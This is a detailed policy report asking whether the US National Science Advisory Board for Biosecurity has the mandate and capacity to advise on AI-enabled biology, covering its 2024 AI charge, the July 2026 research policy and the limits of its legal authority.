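# Can the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advise on AI-enabled biology?

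## What is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and what is AI-enabled biology?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. It can have up to 25 voting members, who can come from fields such as virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, supplies its staff and calls its meetings. The board advises the head of the Department of Health and Human Services and the director of NIH. In 2024 the government asked it to advise on AI models in biology. On 1 September 2026, NIH's official page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* showed five voting members, no report on AI and no meeting since November 2024.

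### Where the board came from

The board dates from the years after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected seventeen others. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), cites the attacks as an example of what one insider with laboratory access can do. After the attacks, some policymakers began to worry that openly published research might help the next attacker.

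The National Academies, a private institution that advises Washington on science, asked a committee led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the problem. The committee met from April 2002 to January 2003. Shea (2007) recounts in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for Congress, that it made seven recommendations, including one for a "National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense" in the health department. The health secretary chartered the board in March 2004, with "Biosecurity" in place of "Biodefense", and it first met on 30 June 2005. Miller reported at the launch, in *New US board for biosecurity*, that the government's approach would rely on voluntary guidelines, with no laws or penalties to enforce them.

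The board's original subject was dual-use research, which is legitimate science whose results could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of what makes a virus virulent can help both a vaccine developer and a weapons programme. Experts never agreed on which research should count as dual-use. Shea describes institutions that used lists of dangerous pathogens, experts who asked whether a result had immediate use in a weapon, and others who wanted to compare pathogens by how easily they spread, infect and sicken. The National Academies preferred to name seven classes of experiment. All of these methods depend on having a particular piece of research to examine. They fit AI models poorly because the same model may be used in thousands of projects, most of them harmless.

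### Advice, review and regulation

The board makes recommendations, which the officials who receive them may adopt, change or ignore. It does not approve experiments, fund laboratories or regulate anyone. In 2005, the health secretary consulted the board before researchers published their reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Its members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and they recommended an accompanying editorial on the biosecurity questions. *Science* published the paper and the editorial in the same issue. The board could not have stopped publication if its members had concluded the opposite.

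A project review body, by contrast, considers one proposed experiment at a time and decides whether, or on what conditions, it should go ahead. Research institutions have long had local panels that do this, called Institutional Biosafety Committees. They oversee experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have cut and rejoined) and can reject proposals. A federal policy of July 2026 created a national panel, the independent third-party review body, which examines potential "dangerous gain-of-function" projects before they receive funding. The policy uses that term for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society.

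The United States has few binding rules in biology that regulators can enforce with penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Other federal oversight often works through grant conditions. A policy of 5 November 2026, for example, requires anyone who takes federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers.

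The board's 2004 charter asked it to give guidance on specific experiments that were unusually complex or of a new kind, and to advise institutions that wanted further help after a local committee had refused a proposal. This was close to project review, although the board could only give advice. The April 2024 charter lists neither task.

Proposals for AI oversight often conflate different jobs. A call for a stronger biosecurity body may mean better policy advice, a panel that clears AI models before release, or an agency that can fine companies. A design that suits one of these jobs can be bad for another. A panel that clears individual projects has to read confidential files and meet deadlines, whereas a policy adviser can do much of its work in public and gains authority from doing so.

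### What counts as AI-enabled biology

AI-enabled biology is biological research or engineering in which AI models design, predict, plan or carry out part of the work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues sort the systems into five categories, but three broader groups are enough to consider who should advise on them: general chatbots, biological design tools and automated laboratories.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In biology, they can synthesize technical papers, explain a laboratory procedure and suggest why it failed. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported OpenAI's announcement that December that GPT-5 had helped improve laboratory procedures over repeated rounds of experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described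 an exercise in which pairs of generalist biologists planned laboratory work with its newest models. Expert graders rated their plans as comparable to or better than those of specialist teams. One task took about sixteen hours with the model, and the graders thought it could have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. This was a tabletop exercise, so it tested planning but not the ability to carry out the work in a laboratory.

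A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules, genes or whole genomes. One of the best known is Evo 2. Its developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life, including those of bacteria and humans, according to *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, which led the project. In August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* the first complete virus genomes designed by a generative AI model. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The team started from a well-studied natural phage with fewer than 6,000 letter pairs of DNA, generated thousands of candidate genomes, filtered them against design criteria, and synthesised and tested nearly 300. Sixteen were exceptionally good at killing the bacterium *E. coli*, according to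 Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), and a mixture of them rapidly overcame bacteria immune to the natural phage.

Anyone can download Evo 2 for free, and people disagree about whether that is wise. Brian Hie, the Stanford engineer who created it, accepts that bad actors could use modified versions. He argues that existing pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that tools like his strengthen the defence against them. But a group of researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments (reported in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about three per cent of biological models have any safeguards. Hie's comparison of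 today's risks leaves open what developers should check before releasing the next model, since they cannot recall it afterwards.

In automated laboratories, robots run the experiments and software chooses some or all of the next ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (5 February 2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, a separate program checked that the robots could physically perform them, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut production costs by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. The result covers a single protein, and people still had to handle the reagents and oversee changes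 to the protocol.

The three groups already overlap. In August, Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested how much of the expertise and labour of a protein-design project a general AI agent could supply, including running specialised design software. On 24 November OpenAI went further by having its general GPT-6 models do the design themselves, through reasoning and code. The models had to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, a property that many medicines depend on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding on all five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the success rate as 35 of 322 tested designs, or 10.9 per cent. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, had reported 19 per cent, though in a separate experiment.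 Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6's shapes and selected the candidates for laboratory testing.

The general model has not made the specialised ones redundant, but it does make a narrow remit risky. An adviser authorised to examine only "biological design tools" could not examine a chatbot that did the same work.

### Why the government wants outside advice

Even specialists find the evidence hard to interpret. The usual measure of danger is "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what textbooks and web searches provide. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared plans for hypothetical biological attacks, made with and without a language model's help, and found no statistically significant difference in their viability. In a 2026 trial, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on virology and molecular biology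 questions as novices who had only the internet. The models improved a great deal between the two studies, but the studies also measured different things, and neither tested novices in a laboratory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who review both, still count hands-on skill as a significant barrier. The Congressional Research Service adds that someone must synthesise and test an AI-made design before anyone knows whether it works. To weigh this evidence, a government needs experts who understand how AI tests go wrong and experts who understand how laboratory experiments go wrong.

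Findings about what AI models can do in biology go out of date within months, so an adviser who spends two years on a report will describe models that few people still use. In April 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got the highest score that SecureBio, an outside testing group, had yet recorded on a test of practical virology knowledge. By the end of June another OpenAI model had beaten every predecessor on three of the group's four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In April Anthropic concluded fairly confidently that its latest model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. In June it reached the same conclusion about a successor, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment".

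Companies also hold much of the knowledge. SecureBio could test GPT-5.6 Sol in depth because OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions were off during the test, which requires the developer's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, covers eight biological and chemical risk evaluations, all of them the company's own. Evidence of actual misuse is even harder for outsiders to get. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users might have been using its models for work that could support biological weapons. It did not claim that the users, who were working scientists, meant any harm. The government would have struggled to learn of these cases if Anthropic had not chosen to disclose them. Bettelheim and Owens describe the current system as voluntary consultation between AI companies and federal officials.

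Companies know the most, but they have products to sell. Federal science agencies also have an interest, since they fund much of the research in question. Shea noted in 2007 that this puts funders and scientists at odds over security rules, and that the usual remedy is advice from people with different interests.

### Six points of comparison

Several bodies could give this advice, the present board among them. Six points decide how well each would do it.

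1. Reach of mandate. A remit that stops at federally funded laboratories misses most AI developers, so the adviser needs authority to examine models, datasets and private companies.
2. Control of its own agenda: whether the body can choose a topic and call a meeting, or has to wait until an official asks.
3. Expertise, in AI evaluation as well as in biology and security.
4. Speed. Useful advice has to arrive while the models it describes are still in use.
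5. Ability to handle sensitive information. This includes company secrets, classified intelligence and information hazards, which are true facts whose spread could help someone cause harm. Rules that require open meetings make this harder.
6. Independence from the AI companies, from the agencies that fund biology and from the White House of the day. It conflicts with the need for expertise, because many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that build them.

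## Has the board already been asked to advise on AI?

Yes, federal officials gave the board a written charge, or task, on AI and computational biology on 21 November 2024, two months before President Biden left office. A twelve-person working group formed soon afterwards, but no report appeared on the board's web page. In July 2026, the White House replaced the federal policy the charge was based on.

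### What the officials asked for

NIH still had the full text of the charge on its website that September. In it, officials asked the board to find ways to identify and reduce risks from computational work in the life sciences. The charge covered in silico research, which is done entirely by computer; computational models, including biological design tools; and datasets. Datasets matter because developers train models on them. An amateur could do little with a table of how thousands of mutations change a virus's ability to bind to human cells, but a model trained on that table might learn to propose mutations that nobody has tried.

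Officials wanted the board to focus on the most serious cases, in which a model or information could directly help someone design a new toxin, a new biological agent or a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" (roughly, one that someone has altered so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease). They were worried about properties such as virulence, transmissibility, survival in the environment, escape from immunity, and resistance to detection or tracing. Their concerns also included harm that researchers might cause by accident. For example, a team that publishes a model to help vaccine developers may not realise that it would work equally well for someone trying to defeat a vaccine.

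The charge set out seven areas in which the board should look for practical options:

1. Publication. Officials wanted clear criteria for weighing the benefits of a computational study against the information hazards of publishing it.
2. Evaluations of AI models, to measure both whether a model can help with a dual-use biology task and how readily it does so.
3. Draft guidance called AI 800-1, on how developers of powerful general-purpose models should manage the risk of misuse. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had written it. The board was to consider how to build this guidance, and later versions, into the development and release of models, datasets and results.
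4. Safeguards on models already in use. The examples were controls on the interface through which customers' software reaches a model, and "know your customer" checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are.
5. Education, so that scientists and their institutions recognise possible misuse.
6. Proportion between safeguards and risk, so that a harmless model does not carry burdens meant for a dangerous one.
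7. Responsible sharing of results, data and models. This included "structured access", in which people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights, the numbers that make it work.

Much of this is routine work for AI companies and fairly different from the pathogen experiments the board had dealt with since 2005. The list covers tests like those SecureBio later ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and customer checks relevant to cases like the five Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Structured access is the alternative to the free release that Evo 2's developers chose.

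The scope also extended beyond specialised tools. Officials named both biological design tools and "dual use foundation models", the government's term for powerful general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The one gap was automated laboratories. Seven weeks earlier, the AI Safety Institute had asked the public for views on much the same subject in a Federal Register notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The institute's list of relevant systems included "autonomous experimental platforms", alongside protein design tools and tools for designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells).

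The charge came out of a policy that the Biden administration issued in May 2024 to govern dual-use research and enhanced pathogens in federally funded laboratories. The accompanying guidance, quoted in slides from the National Academies, encouraged researchers and their institutions to assess in silico (computer-based) projects "on a voluntary basis", especially when they were developing models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. One example was a tool for predicting which genetic changes would help a pathogen escape antibodies. Officials were now asking the board to supply the criteria and tests that laboratories would need to follow this advice.

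The board was a natural choice. Its March 2023 report had informed the 2024 policy, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025).

### A one-hour meeting

The board received the charge at an online meeting that NIH arranged at short notice. NIH's *Office of the Secretary; Notice of Meeting* (2024) appeared on 13 November, eight days before the meeting, although the usual minimum is fifteen. NIH cited "exceptional circumstances", saying that members and other participants with the necessary expertise had scheduling conflicts on other dates. An official had signed the notice on 7 November, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. NIH did not mention the election, but officials who expected to leave in January had an obvious motive to give the board the task before then.

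Government speakers had most of the hour. According to the agenda from NSABB (2024), the chair, Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University, had 5 minutes to welcome people. The White House's senior director for global health security and biodefence and a health department official then had 25 minutes for opening remarks. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, and Lyric Jorgenson, its associate director for science policy, had 15 minutes to present the charge. The last 15 minutes were for the board's discussion and next steps, led by Parker and Cari Young, the acting head of NIH's biosafety and biosecurity policy division.

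Members could hardly have debated seven areas of AI policy in that time, and nobody seems to have planned for them to. The meeting was held to assign the work, which a smaller group would have to do.

### The working group and the silence

NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (January 2025) lists twelve people. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University led the group. Su-In Lee of the University of Washington and T. M. Murali of Virginia Tech came from computer science departments. Newton Wahome led AI work at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the ethics of computing. The other members came from fields such as bioengineering, epidemiology and the governance of genetic engineering.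 None worked for a company that builds the leading chatbots.

In the same month, the health department named Levinson to succeed Parker as chair of the whole board. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's announcement of 7 January, she described the charge as "to develop a roadmap" on AI and its applications in the life sciences, and said she looked forward to learning from experts in AI and computational biology. She was then both chairing the board and co-leading its AI work, which she evidently expected to go ahead.

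The working group may have met or drafted text after that. But under the board's charter, the full board must deliberate on a working group's recommendations before they go to the government, and the group may not report to a federal official unless a statute allows it. The last full board meeting listed on NIH's page is the one at which the board received the charge. Going by that page, no recommendation on AI can have gone through the normal process.

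NIH's page also had no announcement that the work was over, and on 1 September 2026 it still listed the AI charge under "Current Working Group Activities". Somebody had updated the page since January 2025 but left the charge in place. The page gave Levinson a newer job title than the working group's roster did, and it listed Jeffrey Taubenberger as acting director of NIH's infectious-disease institute, a post he took up later in 2025.

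By September 2026, however, the board had shrunk to five members. All five were among the sixteen listed for February 2022 in minutes from NSABB (2022). The two rosters do not show whether the others resigned, lost their seats or finished their terms, or how many left before the change of administration. Only two of the twelve people in the AI working group, Levinson and the bioengineer Karmella Haynes, were among the five.

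A majority of the appointed members makes a quorum, so three of the five would have been enough, and the quorum rule does not explain the board's silence. The charter is a more serious concern, because the version on the page was dated 7 April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless renewed. NIH may have renewed it without posting the new text. If it did not, the board could not meet until it had a valid charter, although it would still exist because a statute requires it.

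In April 2025 the National Academies took up part of the question in a workshop on how to share computational biology research safely, one of the seven areas in the charge. Participants looked for gaps in existing policies and safeguards and discussed case examples, AI safety work and international norms. London co-chaired the workshop with Valda Vinson of the journal *Science*, according to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), and the proceedings came out the same year. Workshops do not issue formal recommendations, so this one could not replace the board's advice. London's role shows that a member of the board's working group could still pursue the subject in public months after the board's last meeting.

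### How the policy under the charge disappeared

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for research that might amount to dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a replacement for the May 2024 policy. It also called for officials to explore ways to manage risky research that receives no federal money. The government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026.

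For the fourteen months in between, the charge referred to a policy that the White House had marked for removal. Some of the charge's central terms came from that policy. For example, officials had asked the board to look at computer experiments that could meet the 2024 definition of "dual use research of concern". If the working group had written criteria around that definition, it might have had to start again in July 2026.

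That was a fair reason to pause some of the work, but most of the charge did not depend on the old definitions. Tests of whether a chatbot can troubleshoot a virology procedure, customer checks, and controls on access to model weights are equally useful under either policy. Officials could have asked the board to keep working on these and leave the definitions until the new policy was ready.

They could also have asked the board about the new policy. The board's charter requires it to advise on federal oversight of dual-use research, including by reviewing policies, and the government was writing such a policy throughout this period. The board held no meeting on the policy. The final text assigns tasks to researchers, universities, funding agencies, intelligence officials, the White House and a new independent review panel, but does not mention the board.

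### What the new policy does about computation

The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that could seriously harm society falls under that heading if it aims at one of these seven outcomes or runs a substantial risk of it:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine;
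- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes and to serious harm may be funded only after the independent panel reviews it.

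One paragraph of the twelve-page document deals with computation. The policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, even when the agent comes from in silico research. Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, is "not prohibited" unless it involves an "entity of concern". This means research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Officials are to keep a list of these. The paragraph also requires the White House science office to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the aim as a clear separation between high-risk research and solely technological studies.

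Some invented cases show where the line falls:

| Project | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| A federally funded US laboratory trains a model to predict which mutations help a dangerous virus escape antibodies | Not prohibited |
| The same laboratory seeks money to build one of the predicted viruses, which could cause serious harm | The panel reviews it if it is potential gain-of-function research; no federal money if it meets the full definition |
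| A federally funded team does the modelling in a country of concern | No federal money |
| An AI company with no federal research money trains the same model in the United States | Outside the policy |

The bacteriophage project of King and colleagues would have crossed this line when it moved from generating candidate genomes on a computer, which is unrestricted, to synthesising them in the laboratory. A federally funded team would have to compare the laboratory work with the definitions. The work would presumably pass, because viruses that attack only bacteria are unlikely to do serious harm to society. If a team used the same method on a virus that infects people, the design stage would still be unrestricted, but the team would face difficulty once it planned to build the virus.

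There is a good case for drawing the line there. A computer file cannot infect anyone, and a ban on broad classes of models would burden much medical research to address a few projects. A plan to build a virus is also much easier to define and inspect than the possible uses of software.

The policy can stop a grantee from making a virus that the grantee's own model proposed. It doesn't stop the grantee from releasing the model to other people, who might build what it proposes and may never have applied for a federal grant. Officials raised this risk with the board in 2024, when they told it to consider models and datasets as possible sources of danger in themselves. The 2024 guidance encouraged researchers to assess such models voluntarily, but the new policy has no equivalent passage.

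It is also slightly inconsistent about information. Under its definitions, the serious harm to society that makes an experiment unacceptable can include an information hazard. So dangerous knowledge can help disqualify a project if it comes from a laboratory, but not if it comes from a computer alone. Laboratory results are more reliable than predictions, which could justify the difference, but that gap is narrowing as models improve.

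Work that is "not prohibited" may still not be exempt from the policy. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must check all their life-sciences research against the definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, as life-sciences research. Someone who only writes software would apparently still have to make the check. It should rarely catch such work, since the definitions concern work with a biological agent, meaning an actual microorganism, toxin or infectious material, or a component of one. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue guidance on how to apply the policy, and they could use it to clarify whether software-only work must be checked.

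A funding rule cannot bind a company that does not need the funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping dangerous research by every US organisation would take further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists privately funded research and the convergence of AI with biology as separate matters for Congress to consider. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, so without an earlier revision the policy's current treatment of computation could remain in place until 2030.

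### The board or the change of administration?

The Biden administration shares some of the blame for this episode, because it waited six months after its policy to issue the charge, when it had sixty days left in office. The board could not have finished in that time. It had taken about a year to produce a report on its previous charge, which it received in February 2022. Any advice on AI would have needed the support of whoever won the election.

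The Trump administration then had more than nineteen months, up to September 2026, to call a meeting or to narrow, rewrite or cancel the charge. NIH's page lists none of these actions. After receiving the earlier charge, the full board met again within seven months, so the same board, under the same basic rules, could make progress when officials wanted its advice. The new administration's priorities are therefore the most likely explanation for the long silence, although it did not formally shut the work down, and the board may have begun losing members before the administration took office.

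But a change of government could stop the work only because the board does not control its own meetings. An NIH official calls them and approves their agendas. If the board could convene itself, it could have met in the spring of 2025, published interim advice on model evaluations and left the disputed definitions for later. Levinson, the chair, had just told the public that she looked forward to the task, but she did not have the power to call a meeting.

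The members barely had a chance to advise on AI, so none of this is much evidence about whether they could have done it well. If the charter is in force, NIH could still revive the charge by reconvening the board with its five current members. Officials would first have to remove the references to the 2024 policy and decide whether they still want advice on models that the 2026 policy leaves unrestricted.

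## Does the board's legal mandate reach AI models and private companies?

The board's legal mandate partly covers AI models and private companies. Its ordinary duties include biological research that builds or uses an AI model, if a federal grant pays for the research. The board can also take up privately funded biology, at least if the health secretary asks. A company's general chatbot is the hardest case, because the board's statute is about the oversight of biomedical research, and training a chatbot is not obviously biomedical research.

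The mandate limits only the subjects that the board can discuss. It does not determine whether the government could act on the board's advice about a company.

### The statute and the charter

Congress wrote the board's present duties in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* section, numbered 42 U.S.C. 283r, requires the board to give federal departments technical advice related to "biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research". After the word "including", Congress listed two particular duties:

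- Advice on the oversight of "federally-conducted or federally-supported dual use biomedical research". This includes reviewing the policies that agencies use to assess and manage its risks.
- The tasks in section 205 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. Under that section, the health secretary can ask the board about training for workers in maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and about how many such laboratories the country needs.

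Section 205 doesn't help with AI, so the argument depends on the rest of the mandate. Federally funded research is the board's main concern, but the word "including" normally introduces examples, so the broader phrase before it sets the limit. On that reading, the board may advise on the oversight of biomedical research regardless of who funds it. A counterargument is that Congress named federal research for a reason, and the general phrase should not be read to reach far beyond it. The broader reading seems closer to the text, since Congress could easily have put "federally supported" in the general duty and did not.

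Congress also let the board consider how new technologies might make biomedical research safer. These could include AI safety tools, such as software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The clause gives much weaker support for treating AI as a source of danger.

The board's April 2024 charter, on NIH's website, repeats these duties almost word for word. It adds that the board will address other issues "as directed by the Secretary", but those issues must also relate to the biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research. The secretary can therefore use this provision to give the board new topics only within that field.

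Earlier secretaries had more freedom to choose what the board considered. The 2004 charter listed twelve duties, according to Shea, the last of which was to address any other issue the secretary chose. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS)'s *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) kept that open-ended clause and described the board's subject as dual-use "biological" research. Under either charter, a secretary could have asked the board about chatbots, whether or not the question counted as biomedical. By 2024, the charter had narrowed the open-ended clause and replaced "biological" with "biomedical", the word Congress had used in the statute.

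Neither the statute nor the charter defines "biomedical". The word usually suggests human health, so it might exclude a model that designs crop diseases. But Congress gave the Department of Agriculture a non-voting seat on the board, and the charter's list of useful expertise includes plant health, so a very narrow definition would be odd. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 avoids the problem by applying to "life sciences research", a broader category.

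### Five test cases

The board might be able to advise on a given project as part of its ordinary duties, only if the secretary directs it to, or arguably not at all.

The board could advise under its ordinary duties on a genome model that a university laboratory trains with a federal grant, provided that someone could misuse the model seriously enough to make the work dual-use. It has already given advice of this kind. In January 2023 it adopted recommendations on research oversight, one of which dealt with bioinformatics, modelling and other in silico work. Slides from NSABB (2023) show that the draft advised against reviewing such work for dual-use risk "at this time", but called for continued assessment as the methods advanced. The members evidently thought that the board could advise on computational biology.

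**NIH hosts a dataset that developers can use to train models.** Advising on this also falls under the board's ordinary duties, at least when the data come from federally funded research. Hosting a file is not itself research, but the statute requires the board to consider the "public availability of information" when it advises on such research. In 2004 a National Academies panel recommended that scientists keep open access to the genomes of pathogens, as Shea recounts. That panel was thinking of people reading the sequences, and the board could now consider whether the recommendation still holds when models are trained on them.

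The board could also influence private companies indirectly by advising on access to federal data. A company that wants NIH's data has to accept NIH's terms, even if it has never applied for a grant, so those terms could affect how it trains its models. The board's advice would have little effect on data that companies had already downloaded or bought elsewhere.

The board could probably advise on a privately funded automated laboratory that runs biology experiments if the secretary directed it to. A laboratory whose robots test proteins or grow viruses for medical purposes is doing biomedical research, whoever owns it. The board's duty to advise on federally supported research does not cover such a laboratory, but its general duty does if the word "including" in the mandate introduces examples rather than a complete list. An instruction from the secretary would remove most of the doubt.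 The board's advice would also cover the software that chooses the experiments, because it is part of how the laboratory does its research. The 2024 charge did not mention automated laboratories, so the secretary would have to add them.

When a non-profit releases the weights of a biological design tool, the board's role depends on who funded the tool. If federal grants paid for it, the board's ordinary duties apply. If donors paid for it, the board should wait for a direction from the secretary. The research is over by the time of the release, but that need not rule out advice, since the board has advised on the publication of finished papers since its first year. Releasing weights is rather like publishing a laboratory method, except that weights take less skill to use. The 2024 charge specifically included decisions to release models.

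If a company trains a general chatbot with no federal money, the board arguably could not advise on the training, because the product is for lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren as well as biologists. If biologists then use the chatbot to plan experiments, that use is part of biomedical research, and the secretary could ask the board about it. The board might, for example, recommend tests that a developer should run before offering a model to laboratories.

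The chatbot danger that worries people most, that someone will ask for help with a biological weapon, is also the hardest to fit into this wording. That person is not doing biomedical research in any normal sense, and a customer check designed to stop them is not really research oversight. The board could reasonably argue that the same checks protect legitimate research from misuse, but this argument takes it far from the laboratory policies that Congress had in mind.

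### Does the charter rule AI out?

Neither the charter nor the statute mentions artificial intelligence, but that does not put AI outside the board's mandate, since a list of every relevant technology would be out of date before the next charter. Neither document mentions influenza either, yet the secretary asked the board about the 1918 virus in 2005. Shea reports that one of the board's first working groups studied the chemical synthesis of viral and bacterial genomes, although that technology did not appear among the twelve duties in the charter.

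The phrase "biomedical research" is a better reason for doubt. Shea raised a similar problem in 2007, using the example of aerosol engineering research that could make a biological weapon easier to spread. Advice on the life sciences might miss such work, and the government had chosen the board's members for their knowledge of biosecurity, not of other fields. General AI research is at least as far from biology as aerosol engineering.

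In 2024 the government nevertheless acted as if the mandate were broad. The charge it gave the board covered safeguards on models already in use, which are mostly a matter for companies. NIH wrote in its notice of the meeting that, "in keeping with the committee's charter", the charge was of vital importance to biomedical research, public health and national security.

This is good evidence of how officials understood the mandate, but it does not prove them right. NIH was justifying the short notice for the meeting, and agencies do not usually announce that they are exceeding a committee's charter. The charge also does not cite the clause that authorises it. Its drafters were fairly careful to limit its scope, tying the work to the 2024 policy on federally funded laboratories and asking about models and datasets "in life sciences settings". The board could consider a general chatbot's use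 in biology, but the charge did not make it an adviser on chatbots generally.

The board probably adopted its 2023 recommendations under its older mandate, which makes them a weaker precedent for the new one. The board voted a month after Congress passed the new statute, but Congress had delayed the new duties until the board finished any work already under way, and the review behind the recommendations had started in February 2022. The AI charge is the only one on NIH's page that came after the new wording. No report followed, so the board never had to show how much that wording covers.

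The board's mandate covers AI models that researchers build for biology or use in biological research, especially when federal money is involved, so the claim that the charter excludes AI is wrong as a general statement. The case for the board advising on general AI safety, or on everything a chatbot company does to prevent misuse, is much weaker.

### What could officials do with the advice?

Even if the secretary asked the board about private AI companies and its recommendations were excellent, the government might have no means of carrying them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that much federal oversight of biology applies only to research that an agency funds, so private research can escape it.

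The gap is wider for AI. By November 2026 Congress had passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI, either in general or in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring developers to secure model weights, submit to review before release, accept outside audits, report incidents or stop deploying a model.

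In the five test cases, officials who wanted to act on the board's advice would have these means:

| Case | Existing means of acting on advice |
|---|---|
| University laboratory with a federal grant | Conditions on the grant |
| Dataset hosted by NIH | NIH's own terms of access |
| Privately funded automated laboratory | Select agent law, if it handles listed pathogens or toxins; otherwise mainly encouragement |
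| Non-profit releasing a design tool, with no federal money | Voluntary guidance |
| Company training a chatbot, with no federal money | Voluntary guidance |

Select agent law is the main exception to the link between oversight and funding. It requires laboratories that hold the listed agents to register, and the Congressional Research Service includes commercial and private operators among those registered. But the law applies to physical possession of an agent, so it would not normally cover a company that has only a model of a virus.

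In 2016 the board recommended extending oversight of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens to work done without federal funding. In 2023 it voted unanimously for a package that would apply equivalent oversight to all relevant research in the United States, regardless of who funded it. At that meeting Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, pointed out that the 2016 recommendation had not been acted on, according to minutes from NSABB (2023). The July 2026 policy again relies on federal funding.

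Officials can do little by objecting to publication, as a 2005 case shows. Researchers without federal funding had written an article on the possible effects of contaminating the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The health department opposed publication, Shea reports, and the journal delayed the article but eventually published it. The board had not yet held its first meeting, but a recommendation from it would not have given the department any more legal power.

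Still, federal funding rules cover some privately funded research. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 counts companies as research institutions if they do life-sciences research. A company that accepts federal life-sciences money must therefore check the projects it pays for itself against the policy's definitions. Each year it must also report any privately funded work that is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.

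Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight if they do research that the policy restricts. Failing to do so may harm their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts, so a biotechnology company that hopes to win government work has some reason to comply. This gives officials little influence over AI models at present, because the policy does not restrict most purely computational research. The board could recommend a similar condition for model developers, such as requiring certain safety tests for federal contracts, but officials would then have to determine whether they had the authority to impose it.

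Advice can also be useful before the government has the power to enforce it. An interagency working group is due to explore ways to manage risky, privately funded research, and the board could help it decide which activities a law should cover. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could use technical advice in its voluntary guidance without waiting for Congress.

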